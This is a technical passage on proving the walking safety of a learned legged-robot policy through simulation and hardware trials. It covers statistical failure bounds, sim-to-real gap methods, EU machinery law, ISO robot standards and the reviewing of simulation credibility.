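In practice, the engineer has to estimate the weight from the same few trials, and errors in that estimate add variance. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calculates this added variance exactly. For normally distributed scores, the weighted correction helps only if the correlation between the two sets of scores exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.10 for 100 matched trials and 0.24 for 20. The formula for pass-or-fail scores is more complicated, but the conclusion is similar. The correlation in the example is 0.57 with two matches and 0.26 with one, so 100 pairs would probably be enough for the correction to help in either case.

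Reusing the trials can also make the result look too certain. In an experiment on protein data with 20 labelled samples, Mani and colleagues found that intervals from the simplest weighted method contained the true value only 87% of the time. Splitting the trials in half and using each half to set the weight for the other corrected the bias in the estimate. Splitting also raises the required correlation to 1/√(n/2 − 2), or 0.14 for 100 trials.

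The engineer should also finish fitting the simulator before the matched trials begin, or the measured difference will be too small.

### SureSim

In October 2025, Badithela and colleagues turned the paired correction into a method called SureSim, which gives a confidence interval that is valid for any number of trials. They tested it with two policies on a Franka Panda arm that picked up objects and put them on a plate or in a box. One policy was trained on 200 demonstrations with a single tomato. The other was π0, a general-purpose robot model, which they fine-tuned on 40 demonstrations for each of seven objects.

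The real tests used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. For each object, the researchers made a 3D model from a single photograph and repeated the test in the ManiSkill3 simulator. They scored each run between 0 and 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp. Because a single simulated run predicted a single real one poorly, they started each simulated test from 20 slightly different positions and averaged the scores.

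With 60 matched trials and 700 extra simulated ones, the average 90% confidence interval for the tomato policy's mean score was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone. By the researchers' count of trials saved, getting the narrower interval from real trials alone would have taken over 25% more effort than the paired method. For π0, the saving was just over 20%. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72 for the tomato policy and 0.59 for π0.

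When the researchers left out the most difficult starting position for π0, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The policy did well from almost all the remaining positions, and the simulator couldn't predict the variation that was left. This may be the most relevant result for safety engineers, who usually test policies that nearly always succeed. The researchers also ran up to 50,000 simulated trials, but SureSim's interval stopped narrowing within about 5,000 because the 60 real trials limited how narrow it could get.

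The guarantee requires the matched trials and the extra simulated ones to come from the same range of conditions. The researchers took the extra objects from a separate online collection, which they filtered to resemble the real ones. They say that no large set of real objects with matching 3D models exists. For the ramp, the engineer can meet this requirement more easily by drawing one long list of conditions and choosing the hardware trials from it at random.

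Simulation can reduce the number of hardware trials much further when it predicts individual results well. *Sim2Val* (2025) compared logged drives of a self-driving car with simulated reconstructions of the same scenes. For the closest distance to other objects at intersections, 138 matched drives gave the same precision as 807 real drives alone. The simulated and real distances had a correlation above 0.9, partly because a distance carries more information than a pass or a fail. However, Badithela and colleagues warn that the paper's statistical method doesn't guarantee its confidence level in small samples.

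### Rare failures

SureSim bounds a mean score, which can be high even if the policy occasionally fails badly. A policy that scores 0.9 in every run has the same mean as one that scores 1 in nine runs out of ten and 0 in the tenth, when it drops the object. The engineer can instead bound the rate of safety failures, since a failure rate is also a mean. But an interval 0.16 wide is far too imprecise to check a failure-rate limit of 0.001.

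Improving the simulator cannot close that distance by itself. Every hardware failure happens under conditions in which the simulated robot either fails too or passes, so

hardware failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate of missed failures

A missed failure is a trial in which the real robot fails but the simulated robot passes. A million simulated runs can make the first term negligible, but estimating the second term, the rate of missed failures, requires matched trials. If n matched trials contain no missed failures, the upper bound on that rate is again 3/n, so a bound of one in a thousand still takes about 3,000 matched trials.

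A method that needs no matching leads to the same number. In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, Chen and Weng (2026) use simulators to place imaginary bets on hardware trials. For every possible failure rate μ, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against μ before each trial. The result y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and the gambler's money changes to

new amount = old amount × (1 + λ (y − μ))

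where λ is the size and direction of the bet. If μ is the true failure rate, the gambler gains nothing on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The engineer therefore rejects every μ against which the gambler reaches 20.

The simulators affect only λ. A bad simulator leads to poor bets and a wide interval, but the interval keeps its 95% confidence. The engineer can also look at the result after every trial and stop at any time, which the fixed-length test doesn't allow.

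Chen and Weng tested the method on a humanoid following speed commands, a four-legged robot recovering from pushes, and a mobile arm locating a target. Their intervals were on average about half as wide as those of nine other methods, some of them old and known to be loose. With up to 30 trials, their intervals were about a third narrower. The simulated physics may explain little of this improvement, because on the humanoid, three versions of a MuJoCo simulation did about as well overall as a large collection of invented probability distributions that contained no information about the robot.

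When the robot never fails, even a perfect simulator can't improve on the 3/n rule. The largest bet the method permits multiplies the gambler's money by almost 1/(1 − μ) after each pass. With that bet, reaching 20 units against a failure rate of μ = 0.001 takes 2,995 passes.

Simulation is still worth running before such a long series of trials. If the policy falls in one simulated crossing in 50, the engineer can probably save 100 hours of walking by repairing it first, and a failure search can show which conditions to try on the robot. These uses reduce the work needed to reach a safe policy, but not the number of clean trials needed to certify it.

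### Testing against a model and its measured error

Another approach is to compare the robot and the model over one short step, measure how far apart they end up, and add that error to the model. If a policy stays safe despite the added error, it should also stay safe on the robot. One hardware run contains many short steps, so the engineer can collect these measurements faster than full trials.

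In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022), Akella, Ubellacker and Ames applied this to a four-legged robot and to the small wheeled robots of the Robotarium, a remotely operated laboratory. The robots had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles.

1. They chose a simple model, a point that moves forwards and turns on command. For the four-legged robot, one step of the model lasted 0.1 seconds, or 100 steps of its walking controller.

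2. They sent the robot to a random place, gave it a random command, and measured the distance between its actual state after one model step and the predicted one. They made 100 such measurements on the four-legged robot and used 600 from the Robotarium.

3. They kept the largest error. After N independent measurements, a new error exceeds it with probability at most ε, at a confidence of

   1 − (1 − ε)^N

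   With 600 measurements, ε is 0.5% at 95% confidence. With 100, it is 3%.

4. They added a random error, up to the largest one measured, to every step of the model.

5. They simulated the controller with these errors among randomly placed obstacles. Three hundred safe runs put the simulated failure rate below 1%, by the same formula.

6. They ran the controllers on the robots. All 40 Robotarium trials and all ten trials with the four-legged robot succeeded, without any adjustment on hardware.

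The formula is the zero-failure rule, with a failure redefined as an error larger than any seen so far. It applies to one step, but a run in these tests could last 200 steps. If errors in different steps were independent, a 200-step Robotarium run would stay within the measured error at every step only 37% of the time (0.995^200 = 0.37). For the four-legged robot, the figure is 0.2%. To guarantee that 99.9% of 200-step runs stay within the error, without assuming independence between steps, the engineer would need about 600,000 measurements.

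A larger error doesn't necessarily cause a collision, because the controller can correct it at the next step. Still, the percentages for the error and for the simulated runs don't combine into a bound on hardware failures. Akella and colleagues describe their controllers as having an arbitrarily high probability of safe behaviour on hardware, but they prove results only for single steps of the robot and for complete runs of the model. For complete runs on hardware, they argue that a controller that does well on the model is likely to do well on the robot. The hardware trials alone give upper bounds on the failure rate of 7% for the Robotarium and 26% for the four-legged robot.

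The random errors in step 4 also tend to cancel out, while a real robot with a worn motor may veer the same way at every step. Without correction, 200 random errors spread evenly between −1 and 1 millimetre typically add up to about 8 millimetres, but a constant error of 1 millimetre repeated 200 times adds up to 200 millimetres. Engineers using this method should therefore also test errors that always push in the most harmful direction.

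### Errors that vary with the robot's state

A single largest error is wasteful if the model is accurate in most situations and poor in a few. A simulation-gap function gives a separate error limit for each state x and command u. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, published in March 2026, compute one in three stages. They place a grid of points over all the states the robot may reach. At each point and for each command, they run a simulator many times and compare the average next state with that of a simple model. They then fit a smooth function above the measured differences and raise it to cover the states between the points:

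error limit = fitted function + L × grid spacing + allowance for random variation

L is a Lipschitz constant, the most that the quantities involved can change per unit change in the state. Without it, measurements at the grid points would give no information about the states between them. The method also assumes a known upper limit on the random variation. In the examples, the researchers estimated both values from data.

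Their first example is a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, driving among obstacles in Gazebo. Their earlier method, from *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024), assumed the simulator had no randomness, and its controller hit obstacles in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs. With the new error limits, the robot had no collisions in 1,000 runs. Collecting the data took 8.7 hours of computing. The second example kept a pendulum within a safe range in the PyBullet simulator. The guarantees hold with probabilities of about 96% and 94%.

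In both examples, the measured gap is between a simple model and a more detailed simulator, so neither guarantee covers a physical robot. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the detailed simulator is close to reality, and list measuring the gap on real robots as future work. Applied to the ramp, this approach would not account for the difference between simulator and hardware.

The guarantee also covers only the average path. For example, a torso that topples to the left in half of all landings and to the right in the other half is upright on average. All 1,000 TurtleBot runs were safe, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. The researchers plan to extend it to individual paths.

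*Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025) presents a related method that replaces the fitted formula with a neural network. The method also needs a Lipschitz constant to cover states missing from the data.

### Why contact strains these methods

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. They consider two robots that behave identically at every measured point. Between two of those points, one robot gets a sudden push to the left and the other an equal push to the right. The measurements can't be used to distinguish the robots or to limit the size of the push. A method that must be right about both robots therefore has to refuse a certificate or allow for an unlimited error whenever the policy enters a region between measured points.

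A Lipschitz constant limits the push, but the measurements can only show that a proposed constant is too small, not that it is large enough. In one test, Huang and colleagues supplied a constant about 32 times too small. It was consistent with the data, and the program certified a plan that hit an obstacle.

Contact makes it hard to find a usable constant L. Suppose the friction coefficient between a foot and the ramp is 0.5 while the foot is still and 0.4 once it slides, a kind of drop that is common in rubber. The foot holds when the ramp is at 26.5 degrees. At 26.6 degrees it slips, accelerates at about 0.9 metres per second squared, and slides 44 centimetres in the first second. A tenth of a degree makes that difference, so L is at least 4.4 metres per degree.

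If the engineer has measured the robot at every whole degree, some slopes lie half a degree from the nearest measurement. The error limit there is at least 2.2 metres, which excludes nothing on a ramp two metres wide. Measuring more finely doesn't help, because the foot also holds at 26.56 degrees and slides at 26.57, which raises L to 44 metres per degree. At a true jump, no finite L is large enough. The same problem arises when a toe either clears an edge or catches on it.

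Using the largest measured error avoids the Lipschitz constant but has a similar weakness. If one of the 600 measurements includes a slip, the simulated robot may slip at every step in any direction, and probably no policy will pass. If none of them includes a slip, the slips may all be among the 0.5% of steps that the error limit doesn't cover. In the search for the A1's worst walking speed, Akella and colleagues had already found that simulation and hardware differed by more than seven times the simulated safety margin, even on a laboratory floor.

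Unstable motion increases the uncertainty because a falling robot magnifies every error. Huang and colleagues show that the final uncertainty is at least roughly the error in one step multiplied by the growth that follows. In the torque-replay example, the uncorrected standing robot's errors grow about 40-fold in one second. A good balance controller reduces this growth, but only while the feet grip the ground.

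Counting failures over complete runs avoids these problems. The zero-failure rule and the paired correction use only the outcome of each run, so they remain valid however abruptly a foot starts to slide. They are better suited than the single-step methods to walking on ground that may be slippery, although they need many more hardware trials than those methods appear to need.

Single-step methods are more promising for a wheeled robot on a level floor, an arm that moves without touching anything, or a walking robot whose feet stay well short of slipping. The engineer can state those conditions as part of the claim and refuse to certify anything outside them. The placement of measurements also mattered in Huang and colleagues' simulated tests. Their program certified 69.5% of a learned policy's safe plans when 400 measurements were spread generally, and 97.1% when the same number were placed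 along the policy's usual routes.

### What every bound assumes

All these bounds assume that the trials are independent, that they are drawn from the conditions of use, and that the robot and its policy stay the same. If any of these assumptions fails, the claim can be false even when the arithmetic is correct.

**Conditions of use.** Suppose the robot completes 2,995 clean crossings on slopes spread evenly between 5 and 25 degrees, and the engineer certifies a failure rate below 0.1%. The cleaning contractor then seals part of the floor with a new coating. If 1% of crossings take place on the coated part, which nobody has tested, the guaranteed upper bound rises to about

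0.99 × 0.1% + 1% ≈ 1.1%

The robot may walk well on the coating, but the old trials can't show that it does. The paired correction doesn't carry over either, because it accounts for the simulator's error on the old floor. Akella and colleagues found a larger difference between simulation and the A1 on their ramp than in the laboratory, so even a careful measurement of that difference applies only to the place where it was made.

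The foot pads in those trials were new and had a friction coefficient of 0.6, enough to hold on slopes of up to 31 degrees. After some months the pads wear smooth, the coefficient drops to 0.45, and the feet slip on slopes steeper than 24.2 degrees. About 4% of the slopes are that steep. If the robot falls whenever its feet slip, its failure rate is about 40 times the certified bound, although the policy and the ramp haven't changed.

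The engineer can prevent this by making the condition of the pads part of the claim. The certificate could require a friction coefficient of at least 0.5, and the operator could check the pads on a tilting plate every month. Alternatively, the engineer could run the original trials with pads of different ages, in the proportions expected in use. To help the engineer choose, a few thousand simulated runs with lower friction can show which changes are likely to matter, and can reveal that worn pads are dangerous long before the real ones wear out.

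All the trials must test the same policy on the same motor firmware, so retraining the policy or updating the firmware starts the count again. Repairs after a failed test also need care, because each new test gives an unimproved policy another chance to pass. A policy with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing the 2,995-trial test. If an engineer tries to repair it after each failed test but doesn't improve it, the chance that it passes within ten tests is 40%.

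Choosing the best of several policies has a similar effect, and Vincent and colleagues show that it requires a stricter test. A simple version divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the candidates, so with ten policies, each would need about 5,300 failure-free trials instead of 2,995.

**Independent trials.** Thousands of crossings can provide much less information than thousands of independent trials. Suppose the robot makes 100 crossings on each of 30 days, and whether it falls depends on something that changes from day to day, such as humidity or a badly calibrated sensor. In the worst case, the 3,000 crossings count as only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is 9.5% instead of 0.1%.

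The same applies to a claim about a whole production run. If a manufacturing fault makes some robots fall but not others, 1,000 clean crossings with each of three robots amount to three trials. At 95% confidence, they show only that fewer than 63% of the robots have the fault. To lower that bound, the engineer needs to spread the crossings over many more robots.

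## What standards and regulators accept from simulation

To sell the robot in the European Union, a manufacturer must complete a conformity assessment, which demonstrates that the machine meets the legal health and safety requirements. A bound on the failure rate is not enough by itself.

### Who decides that a robot meets the requirements

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. A 2006 Directive governs machines until then. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that a correction in July 2023 moved the date from 14 January, which some older guides still give. The Regulation exempts machines specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, so it may never apply to a university prototype.

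For most machines, the manufacturer carries out a risk assessment, compiles the technical documentation, declares "on its sole responsibility" that the machine complies, and attaches the CE marking. Nobody outside the company has to read the documentation first. National authorities can request it for at least ten years afterwards, and they can order a dangerous machine off the market.

A few categories need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess machines. Two of them cover safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A learned walking policy might belong there. Keeping the robot upright plausibly counts as a safety function if a fall could injure someone, but the policy must also be "self-evolving", a term missing from the Regulation's list of definitions. A manufacturer that stops training the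 policy before sale can therefore argue that the policy isn't self-evolving and that it may assess the robot itself. It can't make that argument if the policy performs a safety function and keeps learning in use.

Several legal requirements apply to the ramp. A self-propelled machine must slow down, stop and stay put safely "under all the operating, load, speed, ground and gradient conditions allowed for". It must be stable enough not to fall or overturn. An interruption of the power supply must not create a hazard, and an emergency stop must not create additional risks. The last two are difficult for a legged robot to meet because it may collapse when its motors stop producing torque, and ten thousand simulated crossings with the power on provide no evidence about either.

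The European Union asks for evidence in the form of reports or results of "design calculations, tests, inspections and examinations". A simulation report fits under design calculations. For some parts of a machine, such as the structure that protects a driver if a vehicle rolls over, the Regulation explicitly requires the manufacturer to perform appropriate tests. The stability requirements do not explicitly require tests. So a manufacturer that assesses its own robot may in principle use simulation instead of physical ramp trials, although it remains responsible if the simulator was wrong.

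When a notified body assesses a robot, simulation can reduce physical testing but is unlikely to replace it. In EU type-examination, the body studies the documentation, examines a real specimen and carries out "appropriate examinations and tests". Its certificate lasts at most five years. The manufacturer must report any modification that may affect conformity and obtain additional approval for it. A retrained walking policy would normally count as such a modification. Of two other procedures, one relies on the manufacturer's quality system and the other on checking each unit.

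In the most recent change, the European Union amended the Machinery Regulation in July 2026 so that it will contain the AI safety requirements for machines, instead of those requirements applying directly from the AI Act. The regulation's start date is still January 2027. The European Commission must write the AI requirements, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards for them exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards to show compliance. In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), EUROGIP expects the change to spare manufacturers a second conformity assessment in principle, but notes that its effect depends on what the Commission writes. The new requirements may eventually give more detail on how to test a learned policy.

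### The robot standards

The Regulation sets aims, such as stability, and leaves most of the technical detail to standards. Manufacturers don't have to follow these standards, but if they follow a harmonised one, authorities must start by assuming that the machine meets the requirements it covers (the "presumption of conformity"). A standard is harmonised when the Commission has published its reference for this purpose.

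The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, which ISO (2025) treats as an incomplete machine, and Part 2 covers the finished application. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) harmonised both parts in September 2026, but under the old Machinery Directive. It also repeals that Directive's list of standards from 20 January 2027. After that date, ISO 10218 will give a presumption of conformity only if it is in a list published under the new Machinery Regulation.

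According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, Part 2 now lists almost every safety function a robot application could have and assigns each a default performance level. Performance levels run from a to e and limit how often a safety function may fail dangerously. An emergency stop needs level c by default. A protective stop, which a sensor might trigger when a person comes close, needs level d by default, which means less than one dangerous failure in a million hours.

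No series of trials could establish that a walking policy meets the failure rate for performance level d. The zero-failure rule would require three million hours of walking without a failure, about 340 years. A policy that just meets a limit of one fall in 1,000 two-minute crossings would fall about once every 33 hours of walking, about 30,000 times as often as level d permits. The comparison is rough, because performance levels describe faults in a control system and engineers calculate them largely from component data. But it explains why engineers usually put a simple, separate safety function around a complicated controller instead of trying to prove the controller reliable.

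For an arm bolted to the floor, a protective stop can simply cut the power. A robot that balances may fall over when it loses power, so the stop can cause an accident. ISO's proposal for a new standard noted that existing standards don't cover such robots: ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and the standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites.

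The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. ISO says it covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether on two legs, four legs or wheels. It applies only where the public is excluded or has restricted access, and it leaves out floor-cleaning robots and robots whose speed and direction a person controls. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft, so its requirements could change substantially. DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* shows that a European version is planned. A separate ISO draft on industrial mobile robots excludes balancing robots and refers to ISO 25785-1.

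No finished standard yet specifies how many ramp crossings a manufacturer of a legged robot has to run, or whether simulated crossings count. The manufacturer has to justify its own method in the risk assessment. It would be unwise to design a test programme around simulation assuming that the final ISO 25785-1 will accept simulated tests.

### Force and pressure limits for contact with people

Contact between a person and a robot arm is the clearest case in which a physical measurement is expected. IBF Solutions' article explains that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 incorporated ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that work beside people. It distinguishes quasi-static contact, in which the robot clamps a body part that cannot get away, from transient contact, in which the robot pushes a body part that can move aside.

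The table gives some of the limits from the 2016 edition of ISO/TS 15066. An assessor should take the values for a current test from ISO 10218-2 itself.

| Part of the body | Force, clamped | Force, brief push | Pressure, clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | no higher limit allowed | 110 N/cm² |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 120–170 N/cm² |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 140 N/cm² |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 190–300 N/cm² |
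| Lower legs | 130 N | 260 N | 210–220 N/cm² |

The force and pressure limits both apply, and the contact area determines which one the robot reaches first. On the abdomen, a force at the 110 N limit also reaches the pressure limit if it acts on 0.8 square centimetres. If the contact area is smaller, as with the corner of a gripper, the robot exceeds the pressure limit first.

To measure contact force, testers use an instrument with a force sensor, a spring about as stiff as the body part being tested, and a soft pad that stands in for skin and flesh. A pressure-sensitive film or sensor sheet on top records where the load concentrates. They fix the instrument where, according to the risk assessment, a person could be caught, then run the robot's real program at its real speed and record the force over time. The peak in the first half second must stay below the limit for a brief push, and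 any force after that must stay below the limit for clamping. ISO/PAS 5672, published in 2023, sets out test methods of this kind.

ISO/TS 15066 models a hand as a spring of 75,000 N/m. With that stiffness, the arm in the earlier calculation, which had an effective mass of 2 kg and struck at 0.5 metres per second, produces a peak force of 194 N, well under the impact limit of 280 N. The arm would pass a test of impact alone, but if it traps the hand and its joint keeps applying 50 N m at a distance of 30 centimetres, it presses with 167 N, which is over the clamping limit of 140 N.

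A rigid-body simulator's force readings may depend on the time step, and its point contacts have no area, so it can't calculate a pressure at all. Simulation can still prepare the measurements. An engineer can compute the speed and effective mass of the arm at every point of its program and put the instrument where they are worst. ISO/TS 15066 itself supplies a formula that converts a force limit into a maximum speed:

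maximum speed = force limit / √(stiffness × m)

Here m is the effective mass of the arm and the body part together, which is smaller than the mass of either alone. If a 0.6 kg hand can move freely, m is 0.46 kg and the arm may touch it at up to 1.5 metres per second. If a table holds the hand in place, m rises to the arm's full 2 kg and the speed limit falls to 0.72 metres per second. An engineer can use the formula to choose a speed to test, then use the instrument to check that choice.

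### How other fields judge simulated evidence

Some regulators accept simulation in place of a physical test. Under UN Regulation No. 140, which covers the electronic stability control that keeps a car from skidding, a manufacturer tests one vehicle on a track. It may then use simulation to show that other versions of the same type comply, as long as it has validated the simulator against real vehicle tests. A robot manufacturer could make a similar argument for a version of a tested robot with a slightly heavier battery, but the argument is much weaker for a robot that nobody has tested.

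Three frameworks set out how to judge a simulation when the rules don't prescribe a particular comparison. They use different terms but follow nearly the same steps. V&V 40, published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) in 2018, covers computer models of medical devices, and the US Food and Drug Administration has based its own guidance on it. NASA-STD-7009 covers models that support NASA's decisions. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles require a credibility assessment of any virtual testing, based on guidelines drawn up at the United Nations.

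V&V 40 begins with the question the model must help to answer and the "context of use", which is the model's exact role in answering it. An assessor can evaluate a use such as "ODE will estimate how often this robot falls on dry slopes of 5 to 25 degrees, as the only evidence for a limit of one fall in 1,000 crossings", but "ODE is suitable for legged robots" is too general to assess.

**V&V 40 rates the harm a wrong model could cause.** It combines influence, the weight the simulation carries compared with other evidence, and consequence, the severity of the harm that a wrong decision could cause. NASA and the vehicle rules use nearly the same two ratings. If the ramp simulation serves only to choose slopes for hardware trials, its influence is low, and a bad simulator mostly wastes time. If it is the sole evidence, its influence is at the maximum. The consequence depends on the site. The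 Machinery Regulation allows an autonomous mobile machine to work in an enclosed zone behind guards, where a fall would damage the robot and its load, but on a ramp that people also use, it could break someone's leg.

V&V 40 lists 13 factors, from software quality to the relevance of the validation tests, and the assessor sets a goal for each according to the risk. NASA scores eight factors from zero to four, including the history of the model's use and the quality of its input data. The vehicle rules cover what the simulator can do, how accurate and correct it is, what training its users need, and whether it suits the intended purpose. All three separate verification from validation and call for an account of the remaining uncertainty.

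None of these frameworks produces a failure rate. A reviewer who finds a simulator credible has made a structured judgement that it is good enough for a stated use. That may be sufficient for choosing which of two foot designs to build, but a claim of fewer than one fall in 1,000 crossings still needs statistical evidence.

### A credibility review of the ramp test

Suppose an engineer submits the ODE test as the sole evidence that the robot can cross a ramp beside people. The engineer reports 10,000 simulated crossings without a fall, using a one-millisecond step, 20 solver passes and a friction pyramid aligned in whatever direction ODE chose. The friction coefficient comes from a handbook, and the joint damping is the value at which the simulation stopped shaking. The only hardware data come from 50 ordinary walks on a laboratory floor. Influence and consequence are both high, so the reviewer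 sets a high goal for every item.

| Item | What the file contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Use and conditions | Ranges of slope, surface, load and starting position | Worn foot pads, loss of power and an emergency stop on the slope |
| Safety property | A check on the height of the torso | A check that catches an upright skid |
| Software | The name and version of the engine | The tilting-block and two-surface tests on that build |
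| Numerical error | One time step and one solver setting | Runs with half the step, more passes and a rotated ramp |
| Input data | Handbook friction and tuned damping | Tilt tests of the real feet, and joint recordings cold, warm and loaded |
| Validation | 50 walks without a slip | Recorded slips, stumbles and edge contacts that the engineer did not use for fitting |
| Relevance | A level laboratory floor | Trials on the ramp's own surface and slopes |
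| Uncertainty | A bound of 0.03% on the simulated failure rate | Matched trials that show how often the simulator misses a real fall |
| Records and people | The engineer's report | The policy and firmware versions, and a reviewer who did not train the policy |

The engineer can supply much of this evidence without the robot. The checks on software and numerical error take a few days of computing, and a second person can review the safety property in an afternoon. These checks may also settle the matter early, for instance if the simulated robot begins to fall when the ramp is rotated. Collecting the input data requires a tilting platform and some joint recordings, and also takes little effort.

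The engineer needs to test the real robot on a real slope to establish validation, relevance and uncertainty, since there appear to be no published results for ODE on a legged robot's slips or falls to use instead. A reviewer should therefore reject the file as the sole evidence, but could accept it, once the numerical checks are done, for choosing which slopes and loads to try on hardware, because those trials would soon reveal a wrong answer.

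If the manufacturer fences off the ramp, the consequence is less severe and the goals are lower. Fifty walks on the laboratory floor and a few dozen on the ramp might then be enough, since the manufacturer would mainly be risking its own robot.

### The case for relying on simulation

Supporters of virtual testing can point out that physical tests are also weak evidence about rare events. A notified body that watches ten clean crossings has shown only that the failure rate is probably below 26%. Testing one specimen reveals little about the variation between robots, and a few days of testing won't cover a worn gearbox in warm weather. Simulation would look considerably better if regulators compared it with the physical tests manufacturers actually run, instead of with thousands of ideal ones.

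Cars would need far more testing. On US roads, roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. By the zero-failure rule, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that its automated car does no worse. This is a large part of why vehicle regulators developed rules for virtual testing.

Some tests are also too dangerous to run, such as letting a 40 kg robot fall onto a person or sending it down a wet ramp towards a crowd. Evidence for these cases has to come from simulation or tests on dummies. A simulator that engineers have validated on drops and falls onto instrumented dummies gives a better estimate than guesswork, even if its error is large. Engineers can also use it to find dangerous combinations of slope and load before the robot encounters them.

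### When a review becomes paperwork

On the other hand, a credibility review may reward whatever is easy to document. An engineer could complete six of the nine items in the table above without the robot ever slipping. If those six earned the top score of four on a scale like NASA's, and validation, relevance and uncertainty earned zero, the average would be a respectable-looking 2.7 out of 4, even though nobody had compared the simulator with a single fall.

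NASA's standard grew out of a failure of this kind. In January 2003, a piece of foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers estimated the damage with a model called Crater, normally used for debris of about three cubic inches. The foam was some 400 times larger. Crater predicted damage deeper than the protective tiles, but the engineers discounted the result because the model had overestimated damage in earlier tests. Columbia broke up on its return. The engineers' validation data and their reasonable belief about the direction of the model's error both came from impacts far smaller than this one.

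The 50 laboratory walks, in which the feet never slipped, have the same weakness, and more documents about them would not help. A reviewer can guard against this by not averaging the scores and by setting a minimum score for validation near failure that high scores elsewhere can't offset. The report should also state, next to any overall rating, how many real slips and falls the engineer compared with the simulator, so that readers can see whether the rating rests on any such comparisons.

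Predictions made before a hardware trial are harder to reduce to a paperwork exercise. The engineer would list which of 40 planned stumbles on a padded slope the simulated robot survives, and give the list to the reviewer before testing the real robot. If the real robot falls in several stumbles that the simulator predicted it would survive, documentation cannot hide the errors. Such a trial can show within a day or two that a simulator is unfit for the claim it is meant to support.
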